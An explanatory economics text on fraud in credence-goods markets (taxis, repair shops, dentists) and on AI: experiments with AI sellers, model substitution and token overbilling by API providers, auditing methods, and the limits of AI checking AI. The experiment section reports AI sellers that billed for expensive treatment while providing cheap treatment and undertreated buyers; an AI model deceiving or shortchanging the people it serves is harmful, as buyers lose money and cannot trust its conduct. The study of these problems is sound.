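Field experiments show that sellers adjust their behaviour to what they can guess about a customer. In Athens, researchers posing as passengers took 348 taxi rides. Some behaved like locals, while others told the driver, in Greek or in English, that they did not know the city. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that drivers' detours were about twice as long with strangers as with locals. Drivers overcharged 6% of passengers who seemed to know the tariff system and 22% of those who did not. In a second experiment, overcharging rose from 20% to 37% when passengers mentioned that their employer would reimburse the fare.

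Repair shops in Austria reacted similarly to insurance. They charged an average of about 70 euros to repair a computer, and over 80% more when the customer said an insurer would pay.

The Swiss dentists recommended treatment for healthy teeth more often when the patient seemed to be of low social status. Telling them that an online service was also looking at the X-ray made little difference. Henry Schneider's undercover study of garages found that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. It also found little evidence that concern for reputation changed what mechanics did.

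In medicine, insurance and fees often make overtreatment profitable. One way to remove that incentive is to have one person diagnose and another treat. In a laboratory test of this separation that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, overtreatment fell by 26%, but undertreatment rose by 19%. Efficiency rose by 5% overall, which could be due to chance. Separation also makes little sense for gearbox repairs, where diagnosis is most of the work.

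### Ratings helped and self-diagnosis did not

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested whether looking up their problem and their repairer online protects customers. They bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and slightly loosened the memory modules, so that the machines would not start and made a series of beeps. A technician who opens the case sees the fault at once and only has to push the modules back in. Websites that explain the beeps suggest the memory first and the main board second, so a customer who looks them up gets a useful hint but can't be certain of the fault.

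The researchers sent the laptops to shops in five German cities. Some customers offered no explanation, some mentioned a correct guess, and some mentioned a wrong one. Others only set a price limit, which matched either the correct guess or the wrong one.

The correct guess did not lower the average price much, but the wrong guess raised it substantially. The price limits had the same effect. A limit of 50 euros, which fitted the real fault, saved little, while the high limit more than doubled the average bill. Customers lose on average by mentioning a guess, since they cannot tell whether it is correct.

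In a second round of visits, the researchers found that shops with better online ratings charged less for the same repair. Reviewers seldom mentioned the price and mostly wrote about things they could judge, such as friendliness and whether the repair had worked. Shops that did well on these visible qualities also tended to bill honestly. For books, though, high average ratings could hide doubts about AI authorship.

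The benefit depended on which reviews the customer read. The review site Yelp separates reviews it considers reliable from those it does not recommend. Sellers with more praise in their recommended reviews tended to charge less, while those with more praise in the other reviews tended to charge more. The researchers controlled what customers said about the fault but not the sellers' reviews, so the ratings result is only a correlation. It still supports relying on reputation more strongly than the laboratory experiments did, probably because reviews pool the experience of many buyers.

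### When the seller is an AI system

In his 2025 experiments, Erlei used the same market to study language models. He compared four arrangements: AI buyers with AI sellers, human buyers with human sellers, human buyers with AI sellers, and human buyers with human sellers who could hand their decisions to an AI. He ran each arrangement separately without rules, with verifiability, and with liability. Sellers always competed, and each market ran for a single round.

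All the AI players used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Erlei also tried Claude Opus, OpenAI's GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models, but dropped them because they could not follow the game. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones might set prices or treat customers differently. The results about how people react to AI sellers will probably stay valid longer than those about how the AI sellers behave.

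When AI systems played both sides, every buyer in the simulated markets bought with liability and none bought without it. Buyers stayed out because the AI sellers all asked for more than 3, the most a buyer who expects the worst should pay when there are no rules, and because the AI buyers acted as if every seller would cheat. The buyers were usually right about this, since sellers cheated both when Erlei told them to maximize their own earnings and when he gave them no goal.

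Buyers stayed away even from sellers instructed to maximize the combined earnings of buyer and seller. Under verifiability, these sellers posted equal markups and would have treated everyone honestly. But the buyers could not see the instructions, and equal markups alone did not persuade them to buy.

People were more trusting, and about two thirds of human buyers bought from human sellers when there were no rules. Verifiability did not raise that share, but liability raised it to 78%. Most human sellers were honest, although roughly 30% planned to cheat at least one customer. Only 44% to 50% of buyers bought from AI sellers when there were no rules, but under liability they were as willing to buy from an AI as from a person.

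The table shows total earnings as a share of the maximum. These earnings include the 1.60 that people get for staying out, so the figures are not comparable with those from the 2011 experiment.

| Who sells to human buyers | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| AI with instructions only | 37% | 39% | 84% |
| AI that also received data from human markets | 38% | 43% | 83% |

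In these markets, Erlei had instructed the AI to consider only the seller's earnings. Without rules, it always provided the cheap treatment and billed for the expensive one. When the AI had only instructions, four buyers together earned 3.58, less than the 6.40 they could have had by staying out of the market, while the four sellers earned 5.19. When the AI also had data from earlier markets, it set a price of 7 instead of 5. Buyers then lost money on average, and the four sellers together earned more than 9. People who deploy an AI seller can therefore gain from it even when it makes the market as a whole poorer.

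The data from human markets had a particularly bad effect under verifiability. The AI copied the human habit of equal markups and charged 4 and 8. It earned 2 from either treatment, so buyers could see that it had no financial reason to cheat. About two thirds of them bought, the same share as from human sellers. The AI then undertreated everyone with a major problem. Buyers who expected honesty at these prices could hope for 4 on average but got 1.

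Liability ensured that the AI solved the problem, but not that buyers got a good price. When given only instructions, the AI charged 8, close to the monopoly price, and sellers earned 12.43 while buyers earned 7.61. When given data from all-AI markets, it charged 6, and sellers earned 6.12 while buyers earned 13.74. Total earnings were about the same in both cases.

### Showing or hiding the AI's instructions

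In the last arrangement, human sellers decided whether to let the AI set prices and choose treatments for them. A large majority did, and more did when they could choose the AI's goal. The most popular goals were to maximize the seller's own earnings and to maximize the combined earnings of seller and buyer, while about a fifth of sellers chose fairness. So slightly more than half of those who delegated gave the AI a goal that took the buyer into account.

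Without liability or verifiability, 80% of buyers who could see the goals that sellers had chosen for their AIs made a purchase, compared with 66% of those who could not. Buyers who could see the goals were also less likely to pick a seller with a self-interested AI (11%, compared with 53%) and more likely to pick one whose AI maximized combined earnings (58%, compared with 20%). Total earnings were 74% of the maximum when the goals were visible and fell to 52% when they were hidden, about the same as when every AI was self-interested.

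When every AI was self-interested, showing buyers this goal reduced the share who bought from 70% to 56%. The information is useful to buyers, but it gives sellers a reason to hide the goal. Without rules, sellers earned the most when their AI was self-interested and buyers could not see that. Under verifiability, sellers earned more when their AI's goal was generous and buyers could see it. Under liability, disclosure made no significant difference.

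The result is promising because a business can write down an AI's goal, which it cannot do with an employee's motives. But Erlei guaranteed that the displayed goals were true, and the sellers chose them without knowing that buyers might see them. Outside the experiment, an AI's goal is itself a credence attribute unless someone inspects the system. Customers cannot check whether a business that says "we put clients first" has given its AI that instruction, or whether the AI follows it.

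### Choosing among AI systems of unknown quality

Accuracy is easier to disclose than motives, because a tester can measure it. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to each make 30 decisions about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were fake. For each decision, participants could decide on their own or pick one of ten simulated AI systems.

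Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants had no information about the systems' quality, while others saw an accuracy score. The score was only partly informative, because a third of the lemons also scored high after testing well on poor data.

The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The design implies the following chances of a correct answer from an AI:

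| Lemons among the ten systems | Any system at random | A system with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 81% |
| Six | 45% | 65% |
| Nine | 23% | 34% |

With six lemons, the AI market is worth using only if the score is available. With nine, most high scores still belong to lemons, so people are better off deciding for themselves.

The score led to about 1.2 more correct answers per ten decisions with three lemons and 0.8 more with six. With nine, the gain was small enough that it could have been chance. People picked better systems when they saw scores, but they did not hand over more decisions. They also used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common.

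A separate group faced nine lemons but saw the quality of the data as well as the accuracy score, so they could always identify the one good system. They let it make only 57.7% of their decisions, and as a result got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. People may not fully use the information they need even when it is disclosed to them.

Participants in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues learned after every decision whether it had been correct, but they still misjudged how many lemons there were. A person who asks an AI about a mole or a contract may wait years for that feedback, so the experiment probably overstates how well real users would learn without a label.

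### Paying for AI by the token

Businesses often buy AI through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to a provider's model. They usually pay per token, which is a word or part of a word. They see the answer and the bill but not which model ran, and often cannot check how many tokens it used.

A provider can advertise a large model and secretly run a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of replacing Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model with a version about a sixth of its size, or with a compressed copy. The substitution is undertreatment if the customer's task required the large model, and overcharging if the cheaper one was good enough.

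The provider can do this for only some requests. For example, it might charge 12 per request when the large model costs 10 to run and the small one costs 2. Sending one request in ten to the small model would then raise its average profit per request from 2 to 2.80, or by 40%, and a buyer couldn't detect the substitution from any single answer.

The best evidence that such fraud happens comes from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", which claim to offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 without the official restrictions, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. The study tested three in detail and found that their answers often differed from those of the official services. Some of the connections showed signs of running a different model from the one advertised. Some published research may therefore describe the wrong model, though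 the study does not show that the original developers cheat.

Detecting a substitute is hard because honest providers also run the same model in different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by measuring how surprising a response would be if the advertised model had written it. The test compares that figure with the model's typical responses at the same temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is:

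score = (surprise of this response − typical surprise) / standard deviation

The advertised model sometimes produces an odd response, but a substitute keeps producing responses that are odd for the advertised model, even when the tester changes the temperature. The evaluation used 143,955 responses, including some from 26 genuine connections to two open models. The method requires the advertised model's probabilities, so customers cannot easily use it on a closed model whose developer keeps those probabilities secret.

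Charging by the token creates a separate problem because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how a provider could bill the answer "Tangier, Morocco" as seven tokens when the model had used four. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) proves that charging by the character removes the incentive to inflate the count, since the answer has 16 characters however the provider splits it.

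But reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer, and providers usually hide these steps while still charging for them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which discloses this, and shows a request that used 2,624 hidden tokens. Charging by the character does not help here, because customers cannot count hidden characters either.

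*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes reporting tokens that the model never produced, which is overcharging, from making the model produce useless ones, which is overtreatment. A correct count would stop only overcharging, so *CoIn* (2025) combines two checks. In the first, the provider commits to a coded fingerprint of every hidden token, and an auditor samples the fingerprints to verify the count. The second looks for hidden text that has little to do with the question.

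Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Inflation* that three recent auditing methods fail because they rely on the provider's own reports. They concluded that honest billing needs evidence that the provider does not control.

A fixed price per finished task avoids the counting problem, because the provider pays for any wasted tokens. But it also gives the provider more reason to use a smaller model, so the customer needs a way to reject bad work, such as tests that the code must pass. This in effect makes the provider liable for the result.

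### Which remedy to try first

Liability has the strongest experimental support for both human and AI sellers, so it should be the first choice wherever the customer will notice a failure and can prove it. The suggestions for taxis and for AI sold by the token are based more on the theoretical model than on experiments.

| Market | Try first | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Car and computer repair | A warranty and a fixed price, from a shop with good ratings on a site that filters reviews | Higher prices, and unnecessary work when the fault is uncertain |
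| Taxi rides | A fixed fare before the trip starts | A high quote for passengers who seem lost |
| Medicine and dentistry | A diagnosis from someone who will not earn from the treatment | Undertreatment, and the cost of a second examination |
| Advice from a company's AI | Liability of the company for the result | High prices, and mistakes that show too late to claim |
| Choice of an AI tool | Accuracy scores from an independent tester | High scores for bad systems, especially where most systems are bad |
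| AI by the token | A fixed price per task, with a test that the work must pass | A cheaper model that does badly on whatever the test leaves out |
| Organic food, human authorship | Certification or proof of origin, since buyers never see a failure | A careless or dishonest certifier |

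## Deciding how much to check

Most of these remedies depend on someone checking, such as a patient who asks a second dentist or a company that tests an AI's work before paying for it. Checking costs money, so buyers do less of it than they would if it were free, and sellers know this. The amount of cheating that remains depends on how much a check costs and how much it saves.

### Why competition leaves some fraud

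Darby and Karni traced the problem to two causes. The seller knows more than the buyer, and it costs less to have one person do both the diagnosis and the repair. A driver who doubts the mechanic must pay for much of the work twice to get a second opinion. An honest rival can't easily win that driver over, because the rival can't prove that the diagnosis is honest.

In their account, a firm adds unneeded work until one more piece would not raise its expected profit. Unneeded work earns money if the customer agrees to it, but a longer list of repairs makes the customer more likely to go elsewhere. Suppose a job needs three hours, a garage with free time makes 30 on every hour it bills, and each unneeded hour raises the chance of losing the customer by 15 percentage points.

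| Unneeded hours | Profit if the customer stays | Chance that the customer stays | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| 1 | 120 | 85% | 102 |
| 2 | 150 | 70% | 105 |
| 3 | 180 | 55% | 99 |

This garage earns the most by adding two unneeded hours. If second opinions were cheaper and each unneeded hour drove away 30% of customers, adding even one would lower its expected profit to 84, so the garage would be honest. Repeat business has a similar effect. If each customer who stays brings another 100 later, the garage earns 190 by being honest, 187 by adding one unneeded hour and 175 by adding two.

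The garage in the table has free time. If it were fully booked, an unneeded hour of work would bring in no extra money. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that Darby and Karni discussed overtreatment where sellers have spare capacity, and bills for work never done where they have too little. A full order book therefore changes the type of fraud to look for but does not guarantee honesty.

Some evidence supports the first half of this. *Preventive-Service Fraud in Credence Good Markets* (Karni, 2022) cites the field experiment with 180 Swiss dentists, in which those with shorter waiting times were more likely to recommend unnecessary treatment. The researchers could not assign waiting times at random, though, so the waits may be shorter because patients avoid dentists who overtreat.

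Dulleck and Kerschbamer object that Darby and Karni's result depends on fixed prices, because sellers of verifiable work would choose equal markups if they could set their own prices. But the students in the laboratory rarely chose equal markups, so Darby and Karni's account may describe real price lists better than Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory does.

### Why an idle garage pads the job

The 1973 paper made its argument without a full formal model. Chiu and Karni (2020) set out to supply one in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*. In their model, two garages charge the same hourly price, however busy they are. Customers refuse to pay unless the repair works, so a garage can defraud them only by selling unneeded hours. Customers differ in what a second opinion costs them and in how much they mind waiting, and they learn the length of a garage's queue only when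 they arrive.

Chiu and Karni prove that this market has no equilibrium without fraud. Suppose both garages were always honest and customers knew it. A customer would then leave the first garage only to look for a shorter queue at the second. A customer who finds no queue at the first garage has no reason to leave, so the owner can add an hour to the job without losing the sale. If the other garage's queue is long enough, the owner can also add an hour for customers who went there first, because some of them would rather pay for it than go back and wait.

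Garages have less room to exaggerate large faults, since they cannot recommend more than the longest possible repair. Both garages cheat equally on average because each is sometimes the idle one. If nobody ever has to wait, there is an equilibrium in which both garages recommend the longest repair to everyone. Customers do not try the second garage because it would recommend the same repair, and neither garage gains by recommending less. Chiu and Karni compare this to tourists' taxi rides, where the only limit is how long the passenger thinks the trip could reasonably take.

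In *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, a price war removes an idle expert's reason to cheat. Chiu and Karni instead keep the hourly price fixed, so an idle expert can always earn money by filling an empty hour. This is more realistic, since few garages cut their hourly rate on a quiet afternoon. They leave out reputation, which they expect would reduce fraud.

Karni's 2022 paper addresses part of that question by assuming that dentists and garages have regular customers. A patient whose dentist recommends a filling can pay another dentist for a second opinion. The patient returns to the first dentist if the second agrees, and otherwise switches dentists for good. The second dentist tells the truth because confirming a false diagnosis would only send the patient back to a competitor.

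Suppose an unnecessary filling earns the first dentist 50, a regular patient's future visits are worth 200, and a share *q* of patients get a second opinion. Recommending the filling to a healthy patient then earns, on average,

(1 − *q*) × 50 − *q* × 200

which is positive as long as fewer than 20% of patients get a second opinion. Karni concludes that loyalty reduces fraud somewhat but does not end it. In the model, richer patients are more willing to pay for a second opinion because they mind the financial risk less. Dentists in the model cannot see a patient's income, but real dentists can guess it. That could be why the Swiss dentists recommended more unneeded treatment to patients who seemed to be of low social status.

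### The checking game

The dentist's calculation applies to any seller who can pass off a fake, meaning something that lacks the quality claimed for it. How many buyers will check depends in turn on how many fakes there are.

A seller gains *g* by selling a fake but loses *F* if the buyer catches it. A buyer can pay *k* for a check, which saves a loss of *L* if the item is fake. Compared with an honest sale that nobody checks, the outcomes are:

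| | Buyer checks | Buyer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine item | Seller 0, buyer −*k* | Seller 0, buyer 0 |
| Fake | Seller −*F*, buyer −*k* | Seller +*g*, buyer −*L* |

As long as *k* is less than *L*, no fixed pair of choices by buyers and sellers can last. If all items are genuine, buyers gain nothing by checking, so they stop. Sellers then switch to fakes, buyers start checking again, and sellers go back to genuine items. The market can settle only where neither side gains by changing its behaviour.

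For sellers, this means that a fake earns nothing on average. If buyers check a share *q* of items, then (1 − *q*)*g* = *qF*, so

*q* = *g* / (*g* + *F*)

For buyers, it means that a check saves exactly what it costs. If a share *s* of items are fake, then *sL* = *k*, so

*s* = *k* / *L*

With *g* = 50, *F* = 200, *k* = 2 and *L* = 40, buyers check 20% of items and 5% of items are fake. Changing one number at a time gives:

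| Change | Share checked | Share fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| Gain from a fake doubles to 100 | 33% | 5% |
| Penalty doubles to 400 | 11% | 5% |
| Loss from a fake doubles to 80 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Cost of a check rises to 10 | 20% | 25% |
| Cost of a check rises above 40 | 0% | 100% |

The share of fakes depends only on the cost of a check and the size of the buyer's loss, not on the seller's gain from faking or the penalty for it. If more than 5% of goods were fake, every buyer would check, and faking would become unprofitable. A larger gain from faking leads buyers to check more, and a larger penalty leads them to check less.

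Fraud costs the average buyer exactly *k*, the price of one check, per purchase. In the first row, where *k* is 2, buyers spend an average of 0.40 on checks (20% × 2) and lose 1.60 to fakes that nobody checked (80% × 5% × 40). Halving the price of a check therefore halves the total cost of fraud to buyers.

### What the result assumes

Buyers in the game know what share of items are fake and react to it, but it is doubtful that buyers of credence goods do. If buyers believe that 2% of items are fake, they see no reason to check, and sellers can fake everything without changing that belief. An experiment by Erlei and colleagues with good and bad AI systems showed that even people who get feedback adjust too little.

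Checks in the game are also perfect. If a check caught only half of all fakes, buyers would have to check 40% of items to deter sellers, and the share of fakes would rise to 10%. A check that caught fewer than one fake in five could not deter these sellers even if buyers checked every item, which is why the error rates of AI detectors matter.

In the game, all sellers are also purely selfish. If instead more than 95% of them would never sell a fake, the rest could fake every item and checking still wouldn't be worthwhile for any buyer. The price is fixed too. In a market full of fakes, buyers would soon pay only what fakes are worth, unless some sellers could prove origin and charge for it.

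Finally, the calculation assumes that each buyer pays for a separate check. If ten buyers share one check, each pays 0.20 instead of 2, and the share of fakes that makes checking worthwhile falls from 5% to 0.5%. A reader who posts proof that a book's author does not exist saves other buyers the cost of checking. But each buyer would rather wait for someone else to check.

### Inspectors and the optimal amount of fraud

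A buyer who cannot commit to checking will stop checking once fakes become rare. An inspector who reliably checks a fixed share of items, even when fakes are rare, can deter faking at a lower total cost. Suppose a public agency inspects 21% of items at a cost of 2 each. Faking then loses money, so sellers stop, and buyers no longer need to check. The agency spends 0.42 per sale, whereas fraud and checking would cost buyers 2 per sale without it.

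Companies can use this method in their own contracts. For example, a company that orders 10,000 product descriptions can announce that it will check a random quarter of them and charge a penalty for each fake. The hard part is to keep checking when every check finds genuine work and the checks look like a waste of money.

*Moral Hazard with Counterfeit Signals* (Clausen, 2011) reaches a similar conclusion about people who can forge evidence of their performance. The best contract deters all forgery by punishing evidence that looks forged and treating bad results leniently, so that people lose less by admitting an honest failure. However, if forgery is free and perfect, the market fails completely.

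Weak inspection can do harm. Suppose the agency inspects only 10% of items, and too late to protect the buyer. If buyers know this, they make up the shortfall with their own checks, and the share of fakes stays at 5%. But if they trust the agency and stop checking, a seller earns an average of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25 from each fake, so every seller sells fakes. The case for a government programme therefore depends on how often it would catch dishonest sellers and how buyers would respond, as well as on how much fraud there is now.

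The "optimal amount of fraud" in Darby and Karni's title can be above zero when some sellers gain more from cheating than others. Suppose one seller in a hundred could gain 1,800 from a fake, while the rest could gain 50. Deterring that seller requires inspecting just over 90% of items instead of just over 20%, which adds about 1.40 to the cost of each sale. Without the extra inspections, 1% of items would be fakes that each cost buyers 40. That averages 0.40 per sale, so tolerating these fakes is cheaper than preventing them.

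Raising the penalty to 7,200 would deter the same seller at the original inspection rate. However, many sellers could not pay that much, and inspectors sometimes punish honest sellers by mistake. How much fraud to tolerate depends on the cost of checking.

### When work gets cheaper and checking does not

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies this concern to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the thinking people do. The paper compares the cost of automating each task with the cost of verifying it. The cost to automate falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience and on how long results take to appear. This widens what the paper calls the measurability gap, the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to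 check.

| | People can afford to verify it | Verifying it costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The first widely used AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, belong in the top left cell because a person can judge them in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks belong in the top right cell. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition will push companies to use AI for these tasks anyway, and that companies will leave the work unchecked.

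AI makes fakes cheaper, which raises *g*. On its own, the checking game predicts that this will lead to more checking but no more fakes. That prediction fails if there are not enough people to do the extra checks.

Suppose experts have time to check a quarter of all items, which is enough when *g* is 50. If *g* doubles, they must check a third of items to deter fakes. If they still check only a quarter, a fake earns 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 200 = 25 on average, so all sellers switch to fakes. Buyers then compete for the experts' time until a check costs 40, as much as the loss it prevents. The same happens if *g* stays at 50 but AI doubles the number of items on sale, because the experts can check only an eighth of them. This fits Catalini and colleagues' prediction that income will shift from people who produce work to those who can verify or insure it.

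Catalini and colleagues also expect experts to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and companies now give many of those tasks to AI. They cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly replaces human work instead of assisting it. It will take years to see whether this leads to a shortage of senior people. Catalini and colleagues suggest that practice with AI simulations could replace some of the lost experience.

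Much of the bad work that AI produces comes from mistakes, which checking can catch but not deter, so a check is worth its cost only if the error rate is above *k*/*L*, or 5% with the original numbers. If a better model gets only 1% of items wrong, a check still costs 2 but saves only 0.40 on average. It then makes sense not to check, provided that whoever decides also bears the loss.

Often the company that decides whether to check bears only part of the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs 40 in total, of which the company bears 10 and its customers the rest, the company will not check until more than 20% of the work is wrong. At error rates between 5% and 20%, it saves money by skipping checks that would be worthwhile for the company and its customers combined. Catalini and colleagues call the harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality and propose liability rules that make companies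 pay for it.

### When AI checks AI

Catalini and colleagues warn that replacing scarce expert checkers with a second AI system can create false confidence, because systems with similar training tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose an AI gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a second AI approves every correct answer and misses some of the wrong ones. The result depends on how much their errors overlap:

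| | Errors that the checker misses | Wrong answers among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 10% | 1.1% |
| Largely shared errors | 60% | 6.3% |

A human check costing 2 is worth making when more than 5% of answers are wrong, so it would still be worth making in the second row. But a buyer who assumes that the errors are unrelated will expect about 1% of answers to be wrong and skip the check. Adding a third or a tenth similar system would not help much, because the remaining errors are the ones that such systems tend to miss.

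These percentages are illustrative, and the true overlap probably varies widely between tasks. It should be smaller when the checker has information that the first system lacked. An AI that looks up a cited court case can discover that it does not exist, while one that only rereads the memo may find the citation as plausible as the first system did. A company can estimate the overlap by having human experts examine a random sample of the answers the checker approved, since any errors it missed will be among them.

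### Where machines can check cheaply

Mathematics is the clearest exception to the claim that verification must remain laborious. Mathematicians and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The program applies fixed logical rules, so it does not share an AI author's blind spots. It can check proofs too long for any person to read, and its result does not depend on whether the author was careful, careless or dishonest. In the checking game, *k* is close to zero for these proofs, and so is the share of false proofs that anyone could pass off as correct.

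People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem mathematicians care about, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement may be worthless. If the statement relies on many new definitions, this takes an expert. Even so, reading a page of definitions takes far less work than reading hundreds of pages of proof. How difficult verification is therefore depends on both how precisely people can state what they want and how much human time is available.

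Software is between the two extremes. A computer can run thousands of tests on a program in minutes, but the tests cover only what their author thought of. A person still has to look for security holes, code that colleagues will struggle to change later, and features that work as written but not as the customer intended. If a team's reviewers have a total of 40 hours a week and AI doubles the team's output from 80 changes to 160, the time available to review each change falls from 30 minutes to 15.

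The rule for mistakes suggests how to use those hours. If 5% of changes contain a fault and a review costs 20, reviewing a change whose failure would cost 100 is not worthwhile, because the review saves only 5 on average. Reviewing a payment system change whose failure would cost 10,000 saves up to 500 on average. Fifteen minutes for every change would therefore be too long for the first and probably too short for the second.

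Managers may also discourage careful review unintentionally. Catalini and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick's observation that ordinary performance measures rarely capture verification, and that some employees hide their use of AI while producing much more. A programmer whose manager counts finished changes has little reason to spend an afternoon checking one for errors.

Having AI write the tests saves time but can bring back the problem of shared errors. Suppose a customer asks for a discount on orders "over 100" but means to include orders of exactly 100. An AI that takes the words literally will write code that refuses the discount at 100 and a test that expects the refusal, so the code passes. The customer could spot the mistake within seconds in a list of sample orders and prices, but would take much longer to find it in the code.

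## Setting a price that keeps quality honest, and what buyers will pay

Checking deters a seller only if she loses something when a check exposes a fake. In the checking game, that loss was a fixed penalty of 200. Where no court or contract imposes a penalty, the most she can lose is her future sales, which are worth protecting only if they are profitable. A price that just covers the cost of honest work therefore gives her no financial reason to do it.

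### Why honest goods must sell above cost

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) showed that this problem arises even when reputation works perfectly. In the paper's model, courts don't enforce promises about quality, and sellers don't value honesty for its own sake. Buyers can't judge quality before they pay, but if a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and stop buying its higher-quality product.

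At the competitive price, where firms only cover their costs, every firm still cheats, because it loses nothing when its customers leave and makes a one-time profit by selling low quality at the high-quality price. Buyers expect this and pay only the low-quality price, so nobody supplies the better product.

A higher price can solve the problem. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned high wages because customers trusted them with precious materials.

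Suppose a seller makes one sale per period at price *p*. An honest item costs her *cH*, a fake costs her *cL*, and the interest rate per period is *r*. If she stays honest, she earns *p* − *cH* in every future period, which is worth (*p* − *cH*)/*r* today. If she sells a fake now, she saves *cH* − *cL* and loses those future profits. She stays honest if

(*p* − *cH*) / *r* ≥ *cH* − *cL*

or, rearranged,

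*p* ≥ *cH* + *r*(*cH* − *cL*)

With *cH* = 100, *cL* = 60 and *r* = 0.1, the price must be at least 104. Selling a fake saves the seller 40, and at 10% interest a profit of 4 in every future period is also worth 40.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the same formula and explained why new competitors do not push the price back down to 100. Buyers have no reason to trust a newcomer, so they pay her only 60, the price of the low-quality item. She loses 40 on her first honest sale and needs the later profits of 4 per period to recover it. Established sellers' profits, which can look excessive, only repay what it cost them to become trusted. If newcomers could charge 104 at once, anyone could enter the market, sell one fake for a profit of 44 and leave.

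Klein and Leffler describe another way competition can use up the extra profit. Firms spend it on things they could not resell if they closed, such as a brand name. Advertising can then reassure buyers even if it contains no information about the product, because the firm could not recover what it spent on the advertising if it closed.

Klein and Leffler also assume that a firm caught cheating cannot return under a new name. This assumption is reasonable for a law firm with an office and a client list, but much less so for an online shop whose owner can open another account the same afternoon. Shapiro's discount for newcomers makes a new name costly only if buyers actually pay less to sellers without a history.

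### When fakes are hard to catch

The price of 104 is enough only if buyers always discover a fake. Suppose instead that the chance of catching one in any period is *m*. The seller's saving is certain, but she loses her future profits only with probability *m*, so the condition becomes

*m* × (*p* − *cH*) / *r* ≥ *cH* − *cL*

and the lowest honest price is

*p* = *cH* + *r*(*cH* − *cL*) / *m*

A seller who plans to keep selling fakes until someone catches her faces the same threshold. Shapiro allows for hidden quality in much the same way. In that version, buyers sometimes don't observe the true quality and leave the seller's reputation unchanged, so *r* in the formula becomes *r*/*m*.

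| Chance of catching a fake in a period | Lowest honest price |
|---|---|
| 100% | 104 |
| 50% | 108 |
| 10% | 140 |
| 5% | 180 |
| 1% | 500 |
| 0.1% | 4,100 |

The premium grows without limit as *m* approaches zero, and it exceeds what anyone would pay long before *m* gets there. If buyers value the genuine item at 150, honest supply becomes impossible once *m* falls below 8%. For a pure credence good, *m* is zero unless somebody checks, so without checks no price is high enough to keep sellers honest.

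Paying more can even make matters worse. A fake earns the seller 80 at a price of 140 and 120 at a price of 180, so if she is unlikely to be caught, the higher price only makes cheating more profitable. Buyers therefore cannot infer quality from a high price unless they also have reason to think that fakes are likely to be detected.

Delay in detecting fakes raises the lowest honest price, much as a low chance of detection does. If buyers always discover fakes, but only after *n* periods, Shapiro's model replaces *r* with (1 + *r*)^*n* − 1. For a contract clause whose faults show after ten years, the lowest honest price would be about 164 instead of 104. Guarantees often end too soon to help, as in Shapiro's example of a washing machine that has a one-year guarantee but that buyers expect to last for ten. Rare purchases also raise the premium, because *r* is the interest that builds up between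 one sale and the next.

A minimum quality standard lowers the premium by reducing how much a seller can save by cheating. If the law banned every product that costs less than 80 to make, the premium at *m* = 0.5 would fall from 8 to 4. Shapiro weighs this gain against the loss to buyers who would be happy with the cheap version. For pictures and text that loss would be large, since many buyers want something quick and cheap and do not mind that AI made it.

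### Paying for checks

A seller can raise *m* by paying for inspections. The following calculation is an illustration built on Shapiro's model, not a result from it. Suppose that inspections which catch a share *m* of fakes cost *k* × *m* per item, and that the seller pays for them whether or not she cheats. The lowest honest price is then

*p* = *cH* + *km* + *r*(*cH* − *cL*) / *m*

More checking costs more but reduces the profit needed to keep the seller honest. With *k* = 16 and the other numbers as before:

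| Share of fakes caught | Cost of checks | Profit needed | Total markup | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.60 | 40 | 41.60 | 141.60 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 | 20 | 120 |
| 50% | 8 | 8 | 16 | 116 |
| 75% | 12 | 5.33 | 17.33 | 117.33 |
| 100% | 16 | 4 | 20 | 120 |

To find the cheapest combination, set the derivative of the markup with respect to *m* to zero. This gives *k* = *r*(*cH* − *cL*)/*m*², so

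*m* = √(*r*(*cH* − *cL*) / *k*)

and the markup is

2 × √(*k* × *r* × (*cH* − *cL*))

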